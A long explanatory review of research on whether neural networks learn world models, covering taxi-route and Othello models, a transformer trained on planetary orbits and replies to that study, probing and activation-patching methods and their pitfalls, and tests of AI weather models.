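A model can predict shortest paths without knowing much about streets that no efficient driver would use or how to recover from a wrong turn. Random walks reach and leave the same intersection in many ways, so tracking the location is a good way to predict which moves can come next.

The original comparison doesn't prove that variety made the difference, because the random-walk model also had about 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path model and was trained on 31 times as many routes. Two other results make variety the more likely explanation. The noisy shortest-path model was as large as the random-walk model and was trained on 11 times as many routes as the shortest-path model, but its compression score was even lower. And Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map in a random-walk model with roughly as many parameters as the shortest-path model.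 The random-walk data were still three times as large as the noisy data, so the amount of data may have contributed.

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compared two models trained on equal numbers of examples, using small grids whose intersections had new names each time. The model trained to continue random walks on 4 × 4 grids predicted legal steps on 5 × 5 grids with 98 per cent accuracy. The model trained to find shortest paths was perfect on its usual task but found only 3.6 per cent of straight paths across the larger grid. Further training on random walks raised this to 78 per cent, but the model still depended on the list of past directions at every stage of its processing, whereas the random-walk model had combined them into a location by the eighth of its 12 layers. The two original models differed in task as well as training data, so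 this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety either.

In chess, training on random games was not clearly better than training on human games. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models and played them against a program that chose legal moves to provoke an illegal reply. The program succeeded in 97 per cent of games against a standard model trained on 10 million random games, but in just under 40 per cent against one trained on 16 million human games. The model trained on human games benefited from familiar openings. When games began after 60 random moves, the program's success rate against it rose to 86 per cent, still below 97. More data reliably helped with both kinds of game, but none of the 24 models always followed the rules.

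Changes to the training procedure can help too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the random-walk taxi routes for six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary transformer scored 0.65 for compression and completed 85 per cent of routes with a 75 per cent chance of random detours. Training it to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move raised these figures to 0.71 and 95 per cent. Beckmann and colleagues found smaller gains when they compared the two methods using the code from the original taxi study. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.56, and success on adversarial detours rose from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent.

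Another approach is to train a model to predict several moves ahead, but this can teach it connections that don't exist. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. When it also had to predict two steps ahead, it gave more weight to a move from A to D, which never occurred in the data, because C and D both lead to E. To counter this, they train the model's predictions of later steps to match the internal states it reaches at those steps. They report that this produced more legal routes and better recovery from detours in Manhattan.

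## Did a transformer trained on planetary orbits learn Newton's law?

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This predicted the planets' positions very well but didn't explain them or help with other problems. Later that century, Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that applies to anything with mass. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would only learn to predict them, as Kepler had, or would also learn Newton's law. Their earlier taxi study tested models on the task they were trained for, while the orbit study tests what a model does when it has to learn a new task from a few examples.

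### An accurate predictor of orbits

The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the positions of the star and planets every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate's range of 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun) into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 units wide. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next bins from the earlier ones. Its input did not include masses, velocities or forces.

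The transformer's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position, and a hundred steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which together make up the state. A model could predict orbits without using the state, for example by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing along it.

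### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that has learned the state should fall back on it when learning something new. They test this with what they call an inductive bias probe. Despite the name, it tests behaviour and doesn't read the model's internal activity. It has four steps:

1. Invent a task whose answers depend only on the state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a small set of examples, which means training it further on the new task.
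3. Record the copy's predictions for new inputs.
4. Repeat this with many invented tasks, and check whether the predictions depend only on the state.

A few examples don't determine the right answers for new inputs, so the copy has to rely on some inductive bias, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. The test therefore checks whether the copy is biased towards rules that depend on the state, not whether its answers are accurate.

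When there are finitely many states and the answers are 0 or 1, two scores are enough. Write φ(x) for the state that input *x* leads to, and m_D(x) for the model's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. Taking probabilities over random datasets and random pairs of inputs, the scores are:

- respecting state = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′));
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

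Take the network trained on logs from a spring scale. Log A is "add 3, add 2, remove 1" and log B is "add 4", so both end with a total of 4. Log C is "add 5". Each invented task gives every possible total a random label, 0 or 1. Suppose that after fine-tuning on four such tasks, the copies make these predictions:

| Task | Log A (total 4) | Log B (total 4) | Log C (total 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
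| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B have the same total and get the same prediction in three tasks out of four, so the score for respecting state is 0.75. C has a different total, and its prediction matches A's in three tasks and B's in two. That makes five matches in eight comparisons, so the score for distinguishing state is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375.

A network that used the total would score 1 for respecting state. Over many tasks, it would score 0.5 for distinguishing state, because two randomly labeled totals share a label half the time. The published scores use a different scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model.

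### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the two scores to models of Othello. Their transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, but the model scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A network with the same design but no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same invented tasks.

Training on Othello still gave the network something useful that these two scores didn't capture. The researchers also taught the trained and untrained networks three new tasks that depend on the board, and the trained network did better on all three. On one of them, judging which colour had more pieces, it was right 96 per cent of the time and the untrained network 75 per cent. These results aren't directly comparable with the two scores, because the scores came from openings of at most ten moves and the new tasks used whole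 games.

To find what the models were using in place of the full board, the researchers then fine-tuned a model to draw the board after each move. When it drew the wrong board, that board often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

This suggested that the models treat boards as alike when they allow the same next moves. To check, the researchers calculated the score for distinguishing states separately for two kinds of pairs. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. All five network designs they tried scored higher on pairs with different legal moves. So did models of a simpler world, a walk along a line with five positions, where the three middle positions all allow the same moves. Grouping states this way works well for choosing a legal next move but loses information that other tasks need.

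### Comparing the orbit model with an oracle

Positions and velocities vary continuously, so two orbits are almost never in exactly the same state. The researchers therefore need to measure how similarly a model treats two inputs. For the orbits, they use the average squared difference between its predictions, with a minus sign so that higher means more similar:

Î(x, x′) = −E[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²],

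where the average is over the invented tasks.

They then calculate the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input. They group pairs of inputs by the oracle's value and average the orbit model's Î within each group. If the orbit model generalises from the state as the oracle does, its average will match the oracle's value in every group, and a graph of one against the other will be a diagonal line.

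The researchers ran this test with 100 invented tasks. Each task had 100 examples, and the answer was a linear function of the state. The results were far from the diagonal. The model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

The model might have done badly because a planet much lighter than its star follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so its positions reveal very little about the mass, which is part of the state. To address this, the researchers trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. They also gave it two labelled points from each orbit and tested it only on the rest of that orbit, where the masses stay the same, but it still did badly.

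### Five laws of gravity

Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the original model to predict this force for the planets of our solar system, using 1 per cent of the true values as examples. Many of the predicted forces had the wrong size or direction.

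They next fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, plus two points from each of 1,000 test systems. To find out what rule the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search through combinations of mathematical operations for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples of the predictions and got five formulas for the force, up to a constant factor:

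- [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂)
- cos(cos(2.19m₁))
- cos(sin(0.48/m₁))
- sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
- cos(cos(exp(m₂)))

Three of the formulas don't include distance. The researchers also ran the search on predictions from an oracle, which estimated each force from the two most similar states in its data. That search returned Newton's law for all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues say the transformer generalises as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so the five formulas don't mean that it contains five laws. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when no short formula fits well, and small differences between samples can then change which one it picks. The oracle's results show that symbolic regression could have found Newton's law if the network's predictions had followed it closely. The five formulas are therefore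 good evidence that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but little evidence of what the network was doing instead.

### Was the design at fault?

Two groups published replies in February 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way Vafa and colleagues set up the transformer.

Their first complaint is about the bins. The network represents each bin with an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that starts out random, so the embeddings of neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa's team had released and found that a linear probe could recover a coordinate from its embedding with an R² of only 0.86. They argue that a network without an accurate map of space can't work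 out distances, and so can't work out gravity.

In a simpler problem, predicting points on a sine wave, they found that using fewer bins made the map much better. According to the formula they fitted to these results, a model with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

The alternative is to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues think this is because a network predicting many steps ahead uses its own predictions as inputs, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. With bins, each prediction must be one of a fixed set of values, which limits the drift. Liu and colleagues got a similar benefit by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the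 right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates worked better than bins at every dataset size they tried.

With these two changes, the network made accurate forecasts but did not learn Newton's law. When it could see 100 past positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model. When they let the network see only the last two positions, the probe read the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). They call this a Newtonian model.

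Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. If the time step Δt is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the acceleration. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, so it has to compute something close to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. This makes it less surprising that a probe can find the force in the network.

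The result also depends on every star having the same mass, which meant the network never had to infer how strongly the star pulled. If the masses had varied, two positions would not have been enough to predict the next one, because the same two positions lead to different next positions around a light star and a heavy one. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn how gravity changes with distance, but doesn't test whether it can learn the role of mass.

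The Newtonian network also made less accurate predictions than the Keplerian one. Longer contexts gave lower errors, so anyone choosing between the two on held-out accuracy would have picked the Keplerian network. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would predict more accurately in unfamiliar conditions, but they didn't test this. They also didn't repeat the inductive bias probe, so their experiments don't show whether the Newtonian network would use the force when learning a new task.

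### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

The other reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), defends the original kind of transformer and argues that the test was flawed. Fine-tuning changes a network's parameters, so a network that predicts forces badly after fine-tuning may have encoded them well before it. The researchers trained a transformer of the same size on orbits, froze it, and fitted a linear probe to its activity to predict the force. They compared the probe with other ways of predicting the force on 50 sets of test orbits from outside the training distribution.

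| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The much lower correlation in the first row shows that the probe isn't simply calculating the force from the positions.

Internò and colleagues also examined what fine-tuning changed. The largest changes were in the later layers, where individual units became less closely related to the planet's speed and its distance from the star. Their relation to mass stayed about the same. The researchers attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. They argue that this let the network lose what it had learned about the motion and rely on cruder rules.

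Fine-tuning can also make a model appear to have learned something it hadn't. In tests on a simulated supernova, every network was poor at predicting what would happen next, and linear probes found little trace of the gas's internal energy (a correlation of about 0.2). Fine-tuning a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned to predict internal energy from the fine-tuning examples.

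The evidence that the frozen network contained the inverse-square law is weaker than the correlation suggests. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions produced several candidate formulas. The simplest one that Internò and colleagues list is 1/(1/r + 1.16), in which gravity gets stronger with distance. The one they chose as best is 0.1/r² plus a sine term they treat as noise. They also used the 50 test sets to choose which layer to probe, which would tend to make the result look better. On our solar system, the correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the average error for Uranus was about 70 per cent.

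The collapse after fine-tuning may also be partly due to the learning rate they used, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. They list a rate of 0.001 for adaptation. Vafa and colleagues had tried values up to 0.0005 for predicting force vectors and found that 0.0002 worked best. Larger steps are more likely to overwrite what a network has already learned.

The two replies reach opposite conclusions about whether the standard design learns the force, in large part because they use different standards for success. A correlation of 0.91 means that the probe accounts for at most 0.91², or 83 per cent, of the variation in the force. Liu and colleagues found an R² of about 0.9 in their long-context network and counted it as only partial success, because the short-context network reached 0.999. But Internò's result counts against one part of Liu's explanation. If binned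 coordinates left a network with no usable map of space, a probe shouldn't be able to read the force from it this well. Liu and colleagues checked only the embeddings, and only for a linear map, so the network may work out positions more exactly in its later layers.

### Encoding, using and building on a quantity

Even if Internò and colleagues are right that the frozen network encodes the force, the network still failed Vafa and colleagues' test, which was whether it builds on Newtonian mechanics when it learns a new task. If fine-tuning erases the encoding, the network doesn't build on it under that kind of fine-tuning. The reply therefore changes the explanation of the failure and gives a reason to try gentler methods, such as freezing the network and training only a small predictor on top.

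A network may also encode a quantity without using it for the task it was trained on. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) trained networks to predict the next state of several physical systems, including a planet under inverse-square gravity. A linear probe could read the planet's energy from the network's activity with an R² of 0.80. But when the researchers replaced the encoded value with the value from another orbit, the predicted next state didn't change to match (a correlation of −0.02). This is good evidence that the network wasn't relying on that encoding, though it might have held the same information elsewhere in its activity.

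A probe can't detect faulty predictions either. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) added random errors to the predictions of an exact simulator of a pole on a moving cart, but left its record of the current state intact. A probe could still read the state perfectly, but a controller that used the simulator to plan did worse.

An accurate forecaster might not learn a quantity that would hardly improve its forecasts. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) gives an example from an artificial environment without planets. A network trained to predict the next item in a sequence failed to encode a hidden quantity that it could have worked out from its data. Tracking the quantity would have reduced its training error by only about 0.3 per cent. When Vakalis added predicting the quantity as a second training task, the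 network learned it. The orbit model may have been in a similar position, because its R² was already above 0.9999 and Newton's law could have improved its forecasts very little.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better design helps a network build on what it has learned. They kept the 7,000 bins, the long context and the fine-tuning of the whole network, all of which the replies had criticised. They trained a network with about 109 million parameters on orbits, then fine-tuned it on 25 examples of the force from each test orbit. They then measured how closely the predicted force matched the true force in direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The plain network scored 0.34.

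They then trained another version to predict both each planet's movement relative to its star and how the network's internal activity would change from one step to the next. This version scored 0.54. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without more fine-tuning, it scored 0.41 and the plain network scored 0.27. So the network's design and training affected how well it learned the force, even with the fine-tuning that Internò and colleagues object to. But these results come from a single training run of each version, and 0.54 is far from Newton's law, under which the force always points at the star.

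Christou and colleagues also trained the plain network to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant throughout an orbit. Over five training runs, this cut the average error of its long-range forecasts by 84 per cent, but it didn't consistently help the network learn forces.

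## Can changing a model's internal activity show that it uses the structure?

A probe could read a planet's energy from the activity of Liao and Cao's orbit network, but the network apparently didn't rely on that encoding. To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change the network's activity and see what happens to the output.

Neural networks are unusually well suited to such experiments. Researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, but they can run a network twice on the same input and change one internal value in the second run. Any difference in the output is the effect of that change on that input. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that researchers can observe and set every value in a network, so the usual obstacles to causal inference don't arise. It is still difficult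 to work out which values correspond to something meaningful, such as the state of a board.

### Has the network learned it, or has the probe?

A probe is a trained model, so some of its accuracy may come from its own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predict each word's part of speech from the internal activity of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it. A probe can do this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on random tags selectivity.

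| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe's 97.3 per cent is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn almost any labelling of the words. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The higher accuracy on the first layer may only mean that individual words are easier to recognise there.

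*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one random tag, so the best probe for the control task memorises words. A control is more useful if it targets a shortcut the probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning will let the model recover the answer. Early states work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the average margin was 0.28 with the language model Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26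 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

Even a highly selective probe can't show that the network uses what it encodes. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and one of its units holds the sum of the first two but has no outgoing connections. A probe would read that sum perfectly, even though the unit can't affect the answer.

### Editing the board in an Othello model

The Othello models that Vafa and colleagues tested came from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). That study used a probe, a small neural network that predicts the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe got as few as 1.7 per cent of squares wrong in the model trained on synthetic games, compared with about 26 per cent in an untrained network. The researchers then tested whether this encoded board affects the model's moves.

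The researchers gave the model part of a game and chose one square to change, for example from white to black. They adjusted the model's activity in small steps until the probe's output matched the new board. Later layers also receive unedited activity, so the researchers repeated the adjustment at each layer up to the last. If the model uses the encoded board, its top-ranked moves should now be the legal moves on the edited board. For a board with *N* legal moves, the researchers counted the illegal moves among the model's top *N* and the legal moves missing from them.

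Editing the model's internal activity reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 edits. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have memorised moves for those boards, because they never occurred in its training data.

Linear probes had misread at least 20 per cent of squares in this study. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes did badly because they classified discs by colour, whereas the model encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model's code for a black disc therefore changes every turn. Linear probes classified squares as "black", "white" or "empty" with about 75 per cent accuracy, and as "mine", "yours" or "empty" with up to 99.6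 per cent accuracy.

This also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding a fixed pattern from the probe to the activity at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc instead, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

These results are strong evidence that the model uses the board. The researchers trained the probes only to read boards, not to produce particular moves. If the model didn't use the board, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the probes' patterns to change its moves correctly on so many boards.

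But the board may not be the model's only way of choosing moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that gave the correct legal moves with the first that gave a completely correct board. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, perhaps because a simpler rule works when few squares are empty. Editing the board late in the game still changed the moves correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors, so they suggest that the model combines several methods.

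### Swapping activity between two runs

To edit a board, researchers need to know how the model encodes it. They don't need to know this if they instead copy activity from another run, a method called activation patching or an interchange intervention.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose researchers think it adds the first two at a certain location and then adds the third. They run it on 4, 5, 6 and save the activity at that location. They then run it on 1, 2, 3, replace the activity there with the saved activity, and let the network finish. If they are right, the output will be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

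But an output of 12 has other possible explanations. The table shows what the network would output for 1, 2, 3 after a swap, depending on what the location contributes to the answer.

| What the location contributes | Activity from 4, 5, 6 | Activity from 4, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| The first and second numbers | 12 | 14 |
| The first and third numbers | 12 | 15 |
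| The second and third numbers | 12 | 17 |
| All three numbers | 15 | 20 |

Each of 4, 5 and 6 is 3 more than the number it replaces, so the swap gives 12 whichever two numbers the location contributes. Activity from 4, 7 and 9 gives a different output in every row, so it is a more severe test of the hypothesis.

Even with well-chosen numbers, this test can't distinguish a location that holds the sum 4 + 7 from one that holds 4 and 7 separately for the network to add later, because both would give 14. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the standard score for swaps compares only outputs and doesn't check the proposed model's variables or mechanisms.

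### Testing a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction extends this idea to a whole algorithm. Researchers write down a simple causal model of how the network might solve its task, match each variable in it to a location in the network, and make the same swaps in both. They then measure the share of swaps that lead both to the same output. If the outputs matched for every possible swap, the causal model would be a causal abstraction of the network.

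Geiger and colleagues tried this on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers' causal model compares matching phrases, such as the objects of the two verbs, and combines the results. A network based on the language model BERT judged 88.5 per cent of new pairs correctly, compared with 46 per cent for an older kind of network. At each location, the researchers tried all one million possible swaps between 1,000 examples. For most of the phrases they tested, they found a sizeable subset of examples among which every swap in BERT had the predicted effect. The subsets were much smaller for the older network.

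Probes detected the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location examined in BERT, even after the researchers allowed for selectivity, but swaps showed that the relation affected the answer at only a few of those locations.

Networks often spread a quantity across many units, so swapping whole units can miss it or disturb something else. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that learns a map from the units to new coordinates and makes the swaps there. Training adjusts the map so that the swaps give the outputs the causal model predicts. Because the map is itself fitted, a high score might reflect what the map has learned.

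### Flexible maps can align almost anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a map that can be any reversible function can align almost any network with almost any algorithm for the task the network solves. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that some pattern of activity in each layer would produce each possible output. An extremely flexible map could then perform the computation credited to the network, by identifying the inputs from the activity, computing the algorithm's answer, and setting the activity to a pattern that produces it.

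This happened in their experiments, which used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, swaps matched this algorithm 100 per cent of the time in language models with random parameters, which can't do the task.

Sutter and colleagues had tested the maps on new sentences, but these contained names from the training sentences. When they used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low. So the test cases have to differ from the training cases in a way that would expose memorisation, which a random split doesn't ensure.

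Researchers can also restrict the map, usually to linear functions. In the names task, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only when the language model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that linear maps can also add something of their own. They also miss anything that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

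### Linear maps can connect unrelated quantities

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can produce convincing but false results. It considers the absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule, so no swap should make it appear to.

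Suppose two numbers in a model's activity matter here:

- *g* is −1 after a masculine subject and 1 after a feminine one, and the model ignores it when choosing the verb;
- *n* is −1 after a singular subject and 1 after a plural one, and the model chooses "are" when *n* is positive.

After "The man next to the counter", *g* and *n* are both −1. Changing only *g* has no effect on the verb. But a linear map can describe the same activity using *g* and *n* − *g*. If researchers copy *g* = 1 from a sentence about a woman and keep *n* − *g* at 0, *n* also becomes 1 and the model chooses "are". Gender seems to control the verb only because swapping *g* under this map also changes *n*.

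The researchers found a false feature of this kind in Pythia 1B, a real language model, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also found a way to recognise it, by moving the activity to many points and recording which verb form each point favoured. For the genuine rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, the unedited activity for each sentence was already in the region that favoured its own verb form. For the false rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, the masculine and feminine sentences were separate, but both groups favoured singular verbs because all the subjects were singular. The feminine sentences were therefore not in the plural region, where the rule would place them.

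The Othello edits are less vulnerable to this problem because nobody trained the probes to change the moves. Training a map to make swaps succeed can find such a connection.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

A network may also have many explanations that pass every swap. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check every possibility. One network computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate this, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse".

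The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They also looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the task alone, and found 85 perfect ones. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. Larger networks had more explanations, and fewer than 2 per cent of all the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but didn't usually leave only one.

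Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to predict and control the network's behaviour. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change an output, but not for someone claiming to have found *the* algorithm. The claim that an Othello model uses the board is safer, because it doesn't specify how the model calculates the board or chooses a move.

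Researchers can still use swaps to settle a question when they have good reasons for limiting the possible explanations. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studied networks that read images of digits in which the ink colour was also a clue. All the networks scored at least 97.6 per cent on held-out images, and those that relied on colour scored 100 per cent. Someone who only observed the networks' answers, however many they saw, would mispredict at least 36 per cent of the interventions for at least one network. By making swaps, an investigator can narrow down 64 candidate explanations until all those left predict the same result for every permitted intervention. Those predictions are guaranteed to be right only if the correct explanation was among the 64.

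### Findings in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for the number of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, since probes, swaps and other methods have produced plausible findings in networks with random parameters.

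Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to language models of many sizes, both trained and with random weights, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the features received similar automatic interpretability ratings for both kinds of model.

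The remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on random versions of the network. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5 per cent, of scoring higher than all of 20 random ones. This check would have exposed the perfect swap accuracy in the names task as misleading. It may not catch the false gender rule, because a random network wouldn't have a well-organised code for singular and plural verbs that the map could use.

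*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends reporting a margin of error. Papers usually omit one for swap accuracy, even though they estimate it from a sample of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, develops tests that remain valid when researchers use the results so far to choose new swaps or decide when to stop.

### What the tests support about large models

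Researchers now use swaps to study how language models with billions of parameters solve particular problems. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as the months.

A high score isn't enough to show that a model uses a proposed structure, as a test of two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B illustrates. The test used a hypothesis from an existing benchmark, that models represent whether to carry a one. If they do, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Maps restricted to rotations couldn't produce this change reliably, but the slightly more flexible maps in *Parasite Features* could.

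The researchers then removed the two dimensions of activity that the map had found. Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. So Llama's addition hardly depended on the supposed carry variable, although other parts of the network may have compensated for its loss. The same kind of map could also use the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which are unrelated to carrying. Llama may still represent the carry somewhere else, but this swap isn't evidence that it does.

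A single score can also hide which inputs an explanation works on. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use swap results to separate the inputs where an explanation works well from those where it fails, then look for what distinguishes the two groups. This makes the claim narrower but more useful, because high swap accuracy supports an explanation only on the pairs of inputs tested, as *PLOT* (2026) points out.

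For large models, the best-supported claims are therefore about one quantity, in one part of the network, on a stated range of inputs. They are most convincing when the swaps work on new kinds of input, the same analysis fails on random networks, and removing the quantity makes the model worse at the task. The Othello evidence is stronger than most evidence about language models, partly because the correct board is always known and the game's rules determine which moves should change.

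## What happens when scientific AI models face conditions unlike their training data?

The physics of air and molecules is harder to apply than the rules of a board game, but researchers can often use theory to predict how a system will respond to a particular change. They can then make that change in a model's input and compare the model's response with the prediction. Theory is less useful for predicting how living cells will respond, so researchers make the change in real cells and measure the result.

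### Disturbing an average atmosphere

A physics-based weather model solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI weather model such as Pangu-Weather is a neural network trained on ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Nothing in Pangu-Weather's training requires its predictions to follow physical laws. The model takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours later, using a separate network for each interval.

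Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, started from a seasonal average of the atmosphere, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. The network would normally change this state, so they subtracted that change at every step. If N(x) is the network's prediction from state x, and x̄ is the average state, each step was

next state = N(x) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f,

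where f is a steady outside influence, such as heating. With no influence and no disturbance, the state stays at x̄ for ever. Anything else that happens is therefore a response to what the researchers added.

| Disturbance | What theory and observations predict | What Pangu-Weather produced |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, steady heating in the tropics | Winds converge along the equator, and waves spread to higher latitudes | This pattern, with larger waves in the winter hemisphere |
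| A trough high above the western North Pacific | Storms develop and spread eastwards, mainly in winter | Realistic winter storms with fronts, and much weaker ones in summer |
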